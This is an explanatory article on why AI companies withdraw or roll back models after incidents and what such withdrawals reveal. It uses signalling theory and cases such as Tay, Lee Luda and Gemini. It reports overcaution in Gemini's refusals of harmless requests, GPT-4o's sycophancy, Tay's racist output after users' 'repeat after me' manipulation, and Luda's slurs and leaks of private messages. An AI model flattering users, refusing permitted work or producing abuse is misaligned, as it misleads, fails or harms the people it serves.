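# Withdrawals and rollbacks of AI models after public incidents

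## What a withdrawal is and when it counts as evidence

A company that has released an AI model can usually withdraw it. Most models the public uses run on computers the developer owns or rents, and people reach them through a website, an app or a programming interface. The developer can therefore switch a model off, replace it with an older version or remove one of its functions. Since 2016, companies have taken these steps after public failures ranging from abusive chatbot messages to sexual images of real people.

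Suppose a chatbot answers questions about an accountant with an invented story in which she goes to prison for fraud, and clients who read it leave her. A newspaper reports this, and the next morning the company takes the chatbot offline. The accountant, who never used the chatbot, has to decide what to believe about the company. Its engineers may be looking for the cause and plan to keep the product offline until they find it, or its managers may be waiting for the newspaper to lose interest. The announcement would read the same in either case. The withdrawal helps her because the chatbot has stopped producing the story, but whether she learns anything about the company from it depends on whether a less scrupulous company would have done the same.

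### Kinds of withdrawal

Withdrawal is the broadest term and means that a company takes a released model, product or feature out of use, temporarily or permanently. A pause is a withdrawal that the company announces as temporary, though the word also covers temporarily halting development of something unreleased. In a rollback, the product stays available, but an earlier version of the model replaces the current one. In a restriction, the system keeps running, but the company limits what it does, who may use it or where. Retirement permanently ends access to a model that the company has replaced, and is mostly routine.

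The EU AI Act distinguishes between recall and withdrawal, though people ordinarily call both withdrawal. Article 3 defines "recall" as any measure that aims to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it once deployers (the organisations that use it) have it. It defines "withdrawal" as a measure that aims to keep a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Under the Act, a company that switches off a system its business customers already use has recalled it.

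The company's own label may also not show whether a withdrawal is permanent. A pause with no end date can become permanent without an announcement, and a retirement may be reversible. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page lists its Claude models as active, legacy, deprecated or retired, and requests to a retired model fail. But Anthropic has also promised to keep the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, so it could put a retired model back into service.

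### What a company can change

A deployed system has several layers, and a company can intervene at any of them. If the chatbot tends to follow the accountant's name with a story about fraud, that tendency lies in the weights. To change it there, the company must train the model further or replace the weights. Further training is slow and only partly effective. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a study of how developers can respond to dangers they discover after release, points out that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers shape the model, steers the model away from certain outputs but doesn't directly remove a capability. A rollback replaces all the weights with an earlier set, so it undoes whatever the later training added, good and bad. It doesn't help the accountant if the earlier version produced the same story about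 her.

The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. The company can rewrite it without retraining the model, so it is a natural place for a quick repair. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o, a model in OpenAI's ChatGPT, sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users at the expense of truth or their interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff changed the system prompt late on a Sunday to limit the damage, and on Monday they began a full rollback to the earlier weights, which took around 24 hours. The company initially thought that new reward signals in training had weakened an older one that had kept sycophancy in check. Changing the prompt and restoring the old weights did not alter that training process, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* listed changes to core training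 techniques as separate work still to come.

Filters are separate programs that inspect the user's message or the model's answer and block some of them. A filter on the accountant's name would stop the false story, along with every true sentence about her, and a misspelling might get past it. The remaining layer is access. According to O'Brien and colleagues, a developer can ban particular users, cap the number of prompts, prohibit high-stakes applications or cut off the model's use of outside tools. Their last category, shutdown, ranges from removing a model from the market to destroying it and its data, and includes a moratorium that ends only when an independent reviewer approves the model's return. Shutting off access stops all new outputs at once but doesn't change the model.

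A company can restrict or withdraw a model only while it still controls it. O'Brien and colleagues regard such restrictions as largely unenforceable for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They also expect companies to become less willing to withdraw a model as other businesses build on it. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled Galactica, a language model for science, after three days, before many businesses depended on either. No form of withdrawal removes outputs that people already have, such as saved screenshots.

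### When cost separates the careful from the careless

An action is evidence of the actor's intentions only if actors with other intentions would be less likely to take it. Economists develop this idea in the theory of costly signalling, which goes back to a 1973 paper by Michael Spence. In Spence's model, employers cannot see which applicants are productive, but they can see which ones have degrees. If studying is easier for productive people, a degree can require enough of it that only they will choose to get one. The degree then identifies the productive applicants even if, as Spence assumed for the sake of argument, it teaches them nothing useful for the job.

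Now put two types of company in place of the applicants. A careful company will fix the cause of a failure and a careless company will not. Either one gains some amount B if the public believes it to be careful: customers stay, advertisers come back, legislators turn to other business. Withdrawal also costs each of them something, and a company that weighs only these two amounts will withdraw when the cost is below B. So withdrawal separates the types when

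cost to the careful company < B < cost to the careless company.

Say B is $10 million. If withdrawal costs the careful company $4 million and the careless one $15 million, only the careful company withdraws, so the accountant can infer from a withdrawal that the company is careful. If it costs each of them $8 million, both withdraw and she learns nothing, even though the careful company has given up twice as much as before. If it costs each of them $50 million, neither withdraws. A large loss is evidence of sincerity only if withdrawing would cost the careless company more than B and the careful one less.

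A withdrawal can cost a careful company less than a careless one because the careful company meant to repair the model anyway and pays only for the interruption. The careless company can keep the model offline, pay for a repair it doesn't want, or bring the model back unrepaired. The last option is the cheapest, and if nobody checks, it costs about what the careful company pays. Much of the difference therefore depends on the conditions for bringing the model back. Liability can also raise or lower the cost for either company.

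Trustworthy firms can also be told apart in other ways. Halperin, Ho and colleagues (2019) set out three conditions in *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies*, taken from an earlier model of Ho's, any one of which can let an apology distinguish trustworthy firms from the rest. The trustworthy firm may lose less by apologising, it may value a continued relationship with the customer more, or it may fail in different circumstances from an untrustworthy one. They think the second is the most likely for repeat customers, who eventually find out that a firm is bad and leave. The accountant is in a worse position because she was never a customer, so the company loses no sale if she thinks badly of it.

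A careless company gains more from a show of concern when the public outcry is louder, so a withdrawal at the height of a scandal is weaker evidence of care than the same withdrawal when there is little outcry. A visible step can fairly be called "theatre" if a careless company would take it as readily as a careful one and it leaves both the cause and the harm in place. A step that isn't theatre can still be useless as evidence. If a court orders the chatbot offline, it stops defaming the accountant, but she learns nothing about the company's intentions.

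### How far belief should move

Real companies don't sort themselves so neatly, and the accountant needs probabilities. Suppose she starts with a 0.3 chance that the company is careful, and suppose careful companies withdraw a product after such an incident 90% of the time. If careless companies do so 80% of the time, then by Bayes' rule her new probability is

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.27 / 0.83 ≈ 0.33.

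She has learned almost nothing. If careless companies withdraw only 20% of the time, the last term falls to 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 and the result is 0.27 / 0.41, or about 0.66. The company did the same thing in both cases, and its loss may have been the same. To reach 0.9, she would have to assume that careless companies withdraw only about 4% of the time, which is a strong assumption.

The same arithmetic applies when a company refuses to withdraw a model. If careless companies withdraw 80% of the time, a refusal should lower her probability from 0.3 to about 0.18, while a withdrawal raises it only to 0.33. A refusal is therefore more informative than a withdrawal when nearly every company withdraws under pressure.

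Nobody has measured the 80% or the 20% for AI companies, and outright withdrawals are so rare that good estimates may be a long way off. Observers therefore have to judge the ratio from the circumstances of each case, which is easier if they know the kinds of loss a company can suffer.

### Four kinds of cost

James Fearon brought costly signalling into the study of international relations, and in 1997 distinguished two forms of it. A state can sink costs, as when it pays to mobilise troops, or it can tie its hands, as when its leader makes a public threat that would be embarrassing to abandon. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, argued that two more had gone unnoticed. Costs can fall before or after the moment of decision, and they may or may not depend on what the signaller then does, which makes four kinds.

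A company bears sunk costs immediately and cannot recover them, whatever happens next. An example is the revenue it has already lost while its chatbot was offline. Instalment costs also arise whatever happens next, but later. A company that removes a popular feature for a year loses subscriptions month after month. Quek notes a weakness of instalment costs: the signaller may stop paying them. An open-ended pause has this weakness because the company can end it whenever the losses begin to hurt. Tied-hands costs arise later, and only if a company breaks its word. A company ties its hands if it promises to keep the chatbot offline until an outside auditor has published a favourable report, and agrees to pay a penalty if it brings the chatbot back sooner.

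Reducible costs are the least intuitive kind. The signaller pays now and can recoup the money later only by following through. Quek gives the example of a state that buys weapons in advance, which makes its threat to fight cheaper to carry out. The equivalent for a withdrawal might be a company that takes its chatbot down and immediately pays to rebuild the training data. The company would have needed the new data anyway to fix the fault, so it wastes the money only if the withdrawal was for show and no fix follows.

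Most real signals combine different kinds of cost. In one of Quek's examples, building a nuclear base in an ally's country is a sunk cost and maintaining it is an instalment cost, and both make the promise to defend that ally more credible. A withdrawal can likewise combine lost revenue, a public promise and prepaid repairs.

To see whether people respond to these differences, Quek ran four survey experiments in December 2017 with 1,707 American adults, whom he recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Every participant read that Country X had threatened war if Country Z did not leave a disputed territory. Each then read about one kind of cost, set at random to 0, 2 or 10 on a scale that ended at "extremely costly", and rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The average ratings were these:

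| Kind of cost | No cost (0) | Low cost (2) | High cost (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For three of the four kinds of cost, a low cost made a signal no more credible than no cost did, and only a high cost helped. Even that benefit is doubtful for instalment costs, because the difference between no cost and high cost could easily be due to chance (p = 0.147). For reducible costs, credibility rose both from no cost to low cost and from low to high. Quek suggests that people find it reasonable to expect a signaller to go after money that it can still recover.

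However, the wording alone changed people's ratings by more than most of the costs did. At a cost of zero, the four descriptions mean the same thing, yet their ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. Ratings for reducible costs rose most steepely partly because they started lowest, and at the high cost level they nearly matched those for tied hands. The scenario was also a threat of war between two unnamed countries, which is quite different from a company promising to do better. The results still seem to suggest that a small gesture may earn a company no more credit than an announcement would.

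### From states to AI companies

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University applied the four kinds to AI in its 2023 report *Decoding Intentions*. The report classes public commitments to test models as tied hands and large investments in testing facilities as sunk costs. Accounting tools that track the use of AI chips in data centres are instalment costs because they need upkeep, and spending on interpretable models is a reducible cost. Much of the report concerns governments, but one of its three case studies looks at how companies release language models. It compares OpenAI's decision to publish a system card for GPT-4, describing the model's risks and testing, with Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until a competitor had released something comparable. CSET classed the revenue Anthropic gave up as an instalment cost and argued that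 the delay had made the company's safety commitments more credible.

Anthropic seems to have made a real sacrifice by waiting to release Claude. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the decision lost the company the lead in consumer AI, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. That is the company's own estimate of its loss, and it is harder to judge whether a careless company would have done the same. A competitor did release its model, which suggests that restraint was not the obvious commercial choice. But a company with an unfinished product would also have waited, and outsiders had little way to tell which was the reason. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that some signals are unintentional and that companies may see the costs differently from governments.

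Companies also change. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) use the four kinds of cost to ask how the United States could assure its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They observe that in the standard models, the signaller's type stays fixed, but in reality the people in charge leave or change their minds. They call this the type shift problem, and it applies at least as strongly to companies. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause the scaling or delay the deployment of new models when safety measures lagged behind. Its earlier delay of Claude may have been good evidence about the company in 2022 and still be a poor guide to what it will do now.

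### What late taxis can teach

The best field evidence on how people respond to corporate apologies comes from Uber. Riders whose trip ran very late later spent 5 to 10% less than comparable riders who had arrived on time. In 2017 Halperin and colleagues, three of whom worked for Uber during the research, tested whether an apology could restore that spending. Their experiment covered 1.5 million riders in six large markets. They counted a ride as late if it was among roughly the latest 5% in its city, which usually meant 10 to 15 minutes beyond the estimate.

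An hour after such a ride, every rider outside the control group received an email. Some emails gave a basic apology, some admitted that Uber's estimate had been at fault, and some promised that the company was working to do better. Each of these three messages came with or without a $5 coupon, and other riders received a coupon without an apology. The economists then tracked all the riders' spending for 84 days, subtracting the value of any coupons.

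Apologies without a coupon had almost no effect on spending. In the first week, the three versions changed it by between −0.2% and +0.7%, all within the range of chance, and by the end of the 84 days their combined effect was slightly negative. A coupon, alone or with the basic apology, raised first-week spending by about 1.5%, which is modest against a loss of 5 to 10%. That gain appears only after statistical adjustment. In the raw averages, riders who received only an apology spent as much as riders who received only a coupon ($45.75 and $45.74, against $45.42 in the control group). The difference is clearer in the number of rides, where coupons led to about 1% more trips and apologies alone to no detectable increase. A similar study at Via, another ride-sharing company, also found no effect from an apology without a coupon. An earlier experiment on an auction website found that apologies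 worked better than cash, but there the company offered the money in exchange for a better rating, and customers may have taken it for a bribe.

Halperin and colleagues also randomised further apologies for some of the riders who had a second and a third late trip. The first apology with a coupon had raised spending by about 2%. The second had no significant effect, and the third lowered spending compared with riders who had also had three late trips but received only two apologies. The economists argue that an apology works as a promise, and that breaking it does more damage than not apologising. In a summary for VoxEU, an economics website, they wrote that riders who got an explicit promise, even with a coupon, would have spent more by day 84 if they had received no apology. For those who got the coupon, however, the working paper's estimate is −0.6%, too small to distinguish from zero.

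So a company that withdraws a model, promises that the fault will not recur and then has to withdraw it again should perhaps expect less credit the second time than if it had promised nothing. Much else about the experiment does not apply to serious injuries. It measured future spending, and the accountant has no future spending to measure. Five dollars makes up for a fair fraction of the harm from a late ride, but no coupon could do that for a lost livelihood or a dead child. Riders also find out on later rides whether the company meant what it said, while a person badly hurt by a product gets no such series of trials and would not want one. Apologies worked better after extremely late rides than after moderately late ones because a very long delay is probably the weather's fault, and nobody would reason that way about a very harmful chatbot.

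More fundamentally, the Uber experiment could not show that trustworthy firms apologise more than others do, because it covered one company and a computer assigned the apologies at random. It measured how customers respond to apologies, just as Quek's experiments measured what people find credible, and the imaginary Country X never had to act on its threat. None of these experiments shows whether people are right to find a costly step reassuring. Answering that for AI companies requires looking at what particular companies did and what happened afterwards.

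The accountant would want to know what a withdrawal cost the company, and whether it would have cost a careless company more. She would ask whether the company chose it, since a step that a regulator, a court or a business partner forces on every company alike should not change her belief. She would ask what changed technically, at which layer, and whether the change addressed the cause of the failure. She would ask what remedy the harmed parties received, such as compensation, a correction or the deletion of data, because a company can prove that it is entirely careful about the next person and still owe her something. She would also ask on what terms the product came back, and who, apart from the company, checked that it was fit to return.

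## The shutdowns of Microsoft's Tay and Scatter Lab's Lee Luda

Microsoft's Tay was the first chatbot whose withdrawal made headlines around the world, though withdrawing it probably cost the company very little. Microsoft put Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. It was an experiment by the company's research arm and its search engine unit, Bing, according to *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016). Tay wrote like a young American woman. Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls* explains that it used people's replies to refine its conversation. Microsoft advertised this on Tay's website with the line "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", quoted in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*.

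### Sixteen hours of Tay

Within hours, Tay was repeating racist abuse and then producing its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Users prompted many of the worst posts by telling Tay to repeat after them, but others were Tay's own replies. When someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay replied that it was made up, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. Microsoft took the bot offline after about 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets.

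On Thursday a Microsoft spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users". On Friday Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research division, apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He wrote that his team had built filters and stress-tested the bot but had overlooked this kind of attack, and he took full responsibility for not foreseeing it. He said that Tay would return only when Microsoft was confident it could better anticipate malicious intent. The BBC's Dave Lee pointed out in *Tay* that Peter Lee had not explained what the vulnerability was. Without that explanation, nobody outside Microsoft could tell whether fixing Tay required a better filter or a bot that did not learn from strangers.

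Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online on 30 March while testing it. The bot posted about smoking cannabis in front of the police, then got stuck in a loop, telling people several times a second that they were too fast and should take a rest. Microsoft took it down again and made the account private. The accident is better evidence about the company than the shutdown was. The testing suggests that Microsoft was not only waiting for the newspapers to lose interest, since the company would then have had little reason to test the bot a week later. But Microsoft also failed to keep a bot it considered unsafe off a live account with more than 200,000 followers.

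By closing Tay, Microsoft gave up a research project with little or no revenue, the conversations it might have learned from, and some of the work it had already put in. If it had left Tay running, the abuse would have continued into the following week, when the company was due to hold its annual developer conference, with a heavy focus on artificial intelligence. A careless company would have closed Tay just as quickly, so the shutdown is very little evidence that Microsoft was careful.

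Microsoft never relaunched Tay. In December 2016 it released another chatbot, Zo, which avoided politics and religion. The journalist Chloe Rose Stuart-Ulin tried Zo for Quartz in 2018 and found that it sympathised with a user who mentioned being bullied, but refused to talk when the user mentioned being bullied for being Muslim. Microsoft had dealt with offensive answers partly by blocking whole subjects, which also shut out some of the people Tay had insulted. Still, Zo ran until 2019 without a collapse like Tay's, so the company had evidently learned something about running a public chatbot. Microsoft publicly apologised to the people Tay had insulted but, as far as is known, did nothing else for them.

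### Lee Luda and the messages behind it

Scatter Lab, a start-up in Seoul, launched the chatbot Lee Luda, or Iruda, on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020. The chatbot had the persona of a 20-year-old student and attracted more than 750,000 users in 20 days, according to The Guardian's *South Korean AI chatbot pulled from Facebook after hate speech towards minorities* (2021). By then users were complaining about what it wrote. Input's *South Korean chatbot 'Lee Luda' killed off for spewing hate* (2021) reported that it told one user it "really hates" lesbians. It also abused transgender, Black and disabled people.

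On 11 January 2021, the Korea AI Ethics Association called for the service's immediate suspension. Scatter Lab took Luda offline the same day, according to press reports in the AI Incident Database. The company apologised for the remarks and described the shutdown as temporary.

The other complaint was about how Luda was built. Scatter Lab also ran two apps, Science of Love and Text At, that analysed people's relationships from their conversations on KakaoTalk, South Korea's main messaging service. Users of these apps now learned that the company had used their private messages to build the bot. The conversations also included messages from people who had never installed either app. Another report in the AI Incident Database describes the bot giving strangers names, addresses and bank account numbers.

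Scatter Lab trained Luda's model on about 9.4 billion of the messages, from some 600,000 users, without deleting or encrypting names, phone numbers or addresses. It also put about 100 million sentences written by women in their twenties into a database of replies, according to Jo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*. Luda answered users by choosing one of these sentences, so a user could receive words that a woman had written to her boyfriend.

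Taking Luda offline ended the abusive remarks, as it had with Tay, and stopped the bot from showing strangers sentences from private messages. But Scatter Lab still had the messages, the reply database and the trained model, all of which it had already used without proper consent. The company would have to delete material that outsiders couldn't see to undo even part of that, and someone would have to compensate the users to make up for it.

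Luda's shutdown was voluntary in the legal sense, because the chatbot was already offline when the privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), opened its official investigation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* gives the opening date as 12 January, while *South Korean AI developer shuts down chatbot following privacy violation probe* (Wooyoung Lee, 2021) reports that a PIPC spokesman announced the investigation on the 13th. Scatter Lab lost more than Microsoft had, because it was a small company giving up a sudden success. But it also faced public anger and the prospect of an investigation, so even a careless start-up would probably have shut the chatbot down.

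### The promise to destroy the model

On 15 January Scatter Lab went further and promised to discard Luda's whole database and the conversation model as soon as the PIPC and the Korea Internet & Security Agency had finished investigating, according to Koo, in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*. This is a much better candidate for a costly signal than the shutdown. Deleting a model destroys the asset its developer hopes to make money from, as noted in an analysis published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. If the company really does destroy the model, it also can't quietly bring it back when the anger fades.

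By destroying the whole model, Scatter Lab could also avoid a technical problem. A company can delete one person's messages from a database, but it can't easily remove what a model has learned from them. James Zou, a Stanford researcher, and his colleagues found ways to delete data from simple models that sort items into clusters, as Fortune (2023) reported. Those methods did not work for more complex systems, such as most deep learning models. Developers might have to train these systems differently from the start to be able to remove data later without retraining everything.

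From October 2019 to January 2021, Scatter Lab had posted AI models on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The files included 1,431 KakaoTalk messages that revealed 22 first names, 34 locations and details of people's relationships. Anyone could have downloaded the files, and nothing the company later did on its own computers would remove any downloaded copies.

The promise also did not cover all the conversations stored by the two apps. Scatter Lab said it would delete these only for users who asked, but that it would not use them in future conversation models. The company would lose the model but could keep most of what it needed to build another, and users would have to trust it not to. They had some reason for doubt, because in the same announcement Scatter Lab insisted that the database contained no personally identifiable data and that there was "absolutely no risk" of a leak, while the GitHub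 files had been public for more than a year.

Some users needed the company to keep the database. On 21 January people preparing a lawsuit asked the Seoul Eastern District Court to have it preserved as evidence, and about 400 of them sued the next day, according to Daum's *AI chatbot mired in legal dispute over data collection* (2021). Deleting everything at once would have protected their privacy but damaged their case. Scatter Lab therefore had a good reason to wait, though any deletion would then happen after most reporters had stopped covering the story.

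### The fine, and who checked

On 28 April 2021, the PIPC announced that it had found eight violations of the Personal Information Protection Act and ordered Scatter Lab to pay 103.3 million won (about $92,900). Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021) breaks this down into a surcharge of 55.5 million won and a fine of 47.8 million won. None of the money went to the 600,000 users, for whom it would have amounted to about 172 won (15 US cents) each.

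Much of the case concerned whether the phrase "new service development" in the apps' terms gave Scatter Lab permission to use people's messages to build Luda. The PIPC decided that users who had simply logged in could not have expected their messages to end up in a chatbot, so they had not consented. It also found that the company had collected data from children under 14 without their guardians' consent and had failed to destroy the data of people who had closed their accounts. That last failure gives the most reason to doubt the company's January promise to destroy its most valuable database.

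Scatter Lab said it would carry out the PIPC's corrective orders. There seems to be no public record that anyone outside the company checked that it had destroyed the database and the model. Koo's report of the promise mentions no outside check. Jo and the Future of Privacy Forum describe the decision in detail but mention neither an inspection nor an order to destroy the model.

The PIPC does follow up on its orders. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver, Kakao, Meta and Others Complete Improvements* (2025), the PIPC reported progress on 103 of 108 orders and recommendations that had fallen due in the first half of that year. However, that figure includes companies that had only submitted a plan, and it concerns orders issued years after Luda. The deletion may well have happened, but if nobody checks, a careless company can promise to delete as easily as a careful one without taking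 the large loss that deletion involves, so the promise doesn't help distinguish them.

American regulators handled a similar problem differently. On 11 January 2021, the day Luda went offline, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a settlement with Everalbum, a photo storage company that had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. Everalbum did not start deleting the photos of users who had deactivated their accounts until October 2019, according to Skadden (2021). The settlement required it to delete those photos and the models it had built from improperly used pictures. Debevoise's *Destruction Emerges as a Powerful Enforcement Measure for AI* (2021) quotes the FTC as saying that Everalbum had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception". The company also had to give the FTC a sworn statement that it had made the deletions. A sworn statement is weaker than an inspection,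 but it binds a company more than a remark to a reporter does, because lying in one risks prosecution.

In January 2025 South Korea's PIPC (2025) also ordered the payment company Alipay to destroy a model that scored customers on the risk that they would not have enough money to pay. Alipay had built it with data on about 40 million users of another service, Kakao Pay, without their consent. According to the IAPP analysis, model deletion became a reality in South Korea with that order, while the Scatter Lab case only confirmed that the privacy law covers training data. Kakao Pay challenged its own sanctions over the same events, but a Seoul court upheld its fine of about 6 billion won in June 2026 (Sung, 2026).

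### Luda's return and the users' lawsuit

By August 2021, Scatter Lab was preparing a new version of Luda. Chae (2021) interviewed the company's chief executive, Kim Jong-youn, that month for *Lee Lu-da 2.0*, and Kim said that for some users Luda had been the only friend who accepted them. Luda returned in 2022, first in trials and then as a full service on Scatter Lab's own messaging app. The new bot composed its replies with a generative model instead of picking them from a store of real people's sentences. This changed the part of the design that had shown private messages to strangers, but users of the older apps could not tell from it whether Scatter Lab had destroyed the first model.

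The shutdown does not appear to have done Scatter Lab lasting damage. In its usage policy for zeta, a later interactive-story app, the company lists Luda first among its chatbots "beloved by millions of users" and says its safety measures are based partly on its experience running them.

On 12 June 2025, after almost four and a half years, the Seoul Eastern District Court ruled in favour of the users who had sued, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*. Scatter Lab argued that it had sufficiently disguised the identities in the data, and that training a chatbot was scientific research, which does not legally require consent. The court rejected both arguments and found that the company had never obtained clear and meaningful consent. It awarded between 100,000 won (about $73) and 400,000 won per person, according to Wooyoung Lee's *South Korean AI developer appeals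 court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit* (2025). The lowest award is about 580 times the fine per user. Scatter Lab appealed, and no appeal ruling appears to be public as of December 2026, so the sums could still change.

The people Luda had abused got much less than the app users did. The PIPC could investigate only breaches of privacy law, and for the slurs Scatter Lab offered an apology and a promise to improve the bot. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, studied 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database and found tentative evidence that, where no legislation supports the harmed parties, organisations tend to receive more substantial responses than individual users. With Luda, the law made a similar difference between two groups of individuals, because a privacy statute gave the app users recourse to a regulator and eventually a court, while the people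 the bot had insulted had to rely on the company's goodwill.

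## Google's pause on Gemini images of people, 2024

Google stopped its chatbot Gemini from drawing people in February 2024 and kept the function off for six months, apparently without an order from any regulator or court. Google had added a feature that generated pictures from written requests at the start of that month. Unlike Tay, an experiment that Microsoft abandoned, Gemini was Google's main competitor to ChatGPT, and it had been called Bard until 8 February, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google apologizes over Gemini image generation inaccuracies* (2024).

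### The fault in the tuning

Semafor's *Google CEO calls AI tool’s controversial responses ‘completely unacceptable’* (2024) reported that users who asked for Vikings, Nazis or the Pope received pictures of women or people of colour, and that Gemini sometimes declined to depict white people at all. The political scientist Yascha Mounk wrote in The Spectator that Gemini drew Black Africans when asked for residents of Nigeria and Asian men when asked for Chinese kings, but that its top results for an English king included a woman and a Black man.

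*Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), which Google published on 23 February, gave two causes. First, Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because its users live all over the world and someone who asks for football players may not want them all to be of one ethnicity. The tuning did not account for requests where a range was plainly wrong. Second, the model had become much more cautious than Google intended, and refused harmless requests that it wrongly treated as sensitive. Raghavan, a senior vice president, wrote that Google had never wanted Gemini to refuse to show any particular group.

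Raghavan did not explain what the tuning involved. According to Casey Newton in Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures*, Gemini rewrote users' prompts to add diversity before generating images. A request for a German soldier of the 1930s could therefore reach the image model with an ethnicity the user hadn't mentioned. Newton had seen OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3 do the same. Developers rewrite prompts partly to make up for training data in which some groups are scarce. Without such rewriting, an early version of the image generator Midjourney tended to produce much the same portrait of a white person each time a user entered "woman".

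Semafor's Reed Albergotti also blamed the software on top of the model, not the model itself. If that is right, Google could have fixed the fault without retraining the model. It could also have found the fault before launch by requesting images of a few historical figures. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin attributed the failure mostly to a lack of thorough testing, according to Fortune (2024). Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told Newton that the problem was solvable with a lot of work, but that Google's staff had probably lacked the resources to do it properly in the time available.

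### A pause instead of a patch

Google first promised to fix the feature while leaving it running. On 21 February it said it was working to improve the historical pictures "immediately", according to Tom's Guide's *Google Gemini temporarily halts AI-generated images of humans amid uproar* (2024). A day later it paused all images of people and promised an improved version "soon". Android Central's *Google halts AI image generation on Gemini following backlash* noted that users could still make pictures without people, such as pictures of animals. The chatbot also still answered questions in text.

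The quickest patch would have been to stop adding diversity to prompts. That might have eliminated the images of Black Nazis within hours, but it would also have brought back the results the rewriting was meant to prevent, such as nearly every chief executive being shown as a white man. A better patch would have to distinguish requests that call for a range of people from those that do not, and Google would have to test it on a great many prompts. If the feature had stayed on during that work, users would have kept generating embarrassing pictures for weeks. The pause stopped those pictures at once, but it also blocked harmless pictures of people.

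Google left the Gemini chatbot running, although some of its text answers had also offended people. It had told some users that it was "impossible to say" whether Elon Musk's memes were worse than Adolf Hitler, and its answers about Hamas and Gaza had also drawn objections. By early March it was answering simple questions about Gaza by suggesting Google Search, according to The Irish Times' *Google investors worried by latest AI blunders* (2024). Suspending all of Gemini would have left Google without a rival to ChatGPT, so it withdrew a three-week-old feature it could spare and only restricted the product it needed. This decision does not show that Google was careful, because a careless company would have had the same reason to make it.

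### The fall in Alphabet's shares

The figure most often cited for the pause is a $96.9 billion loss in the market value of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet's shares fell 5.4% in the days after Google announced the pause on Thursday 22 February, taking its market value from $1.798 trillion to $1.702 trillion, according to Fox Business' *Google loses $96B in value on Gemini fallout*. The S&P 500 fell 0.3% over the same period and the Nasdaq Composite fell 0.6%. Alphabet would have lost $5 billion to $11 billion if it had moved with either index, so factors specific to the company account for roughly $86 billion to $92 billion of the loss.

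It is much harder to say how much of the fall in Alphabet's shares was due to the pause. Most of it came on Monday 26 February, when the shares dropped by as much as 4.4%, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet drops during renewed fears about Google’s AI offerings*. Reuters' *Google aims to relaunch Gemini AI image tool in a few weeks* (2024) reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said the same day that he hoped to have the feature back in the "next couple of weeks, few weeks". Investors therefore had little reason to expect a long absence, and the analysts who explained the fall had other concerns. Rob Sanderson of Loop Capital called the episode a "meaningful blunder" which suggested that Google was behind its competitors and executing badly (quoted in Greek Reporter, 2024). Ben Reitzes of Melius Research told clients that people who came to distrust Google's AI might also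 stop using its search engine.

The failure caused these costs, and Google would have borne them whether or not it paused the feature. If it had left the feature on, the shares might well have fallen further. A fall in the share price also does little to distinguish careful companies from careless ones, since investors who fear for a company's search business will sell its shares in either case.

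Alphabet's loss in market value did not last. On 26 April 2024 its shares rose 10% after strong results, adding almost $200 billion, about twice the $97 billion it had lost in February. The company closed that day at $2.15 trillion, according to The Edge Malaysia, although Gemini still could not generate images of people. By April 2026 Alphabet was worth $4.4 trillion, according to Liedtke's *Google shares hit all-time high on blowout earnings* (2026). A month later Google put Gemini's regular users at 900 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Google is starting to win the AI race* (2026). During the pause, Google went six months without a popular function, lost some subscribers who might have paid for it, and used engineers' time. Nobody outside the company can calculate the cost, but it was probably a tiny fraction of $97 billion.

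### The harmed parties and the terms of return

The harm was mainly misrepresentation and offence. White users found that Gemini would not draw people who looked like them, and other users saw people of colour in the uniform of the Nazi regime, which had persecuted people of colour. Nobody appears to have shown a financial loss, and the pictures could offend without depicting a real, living person, unlike the sexualised images that people later made with Grok. It would be hard to say whom Google should have compensated, or how much.

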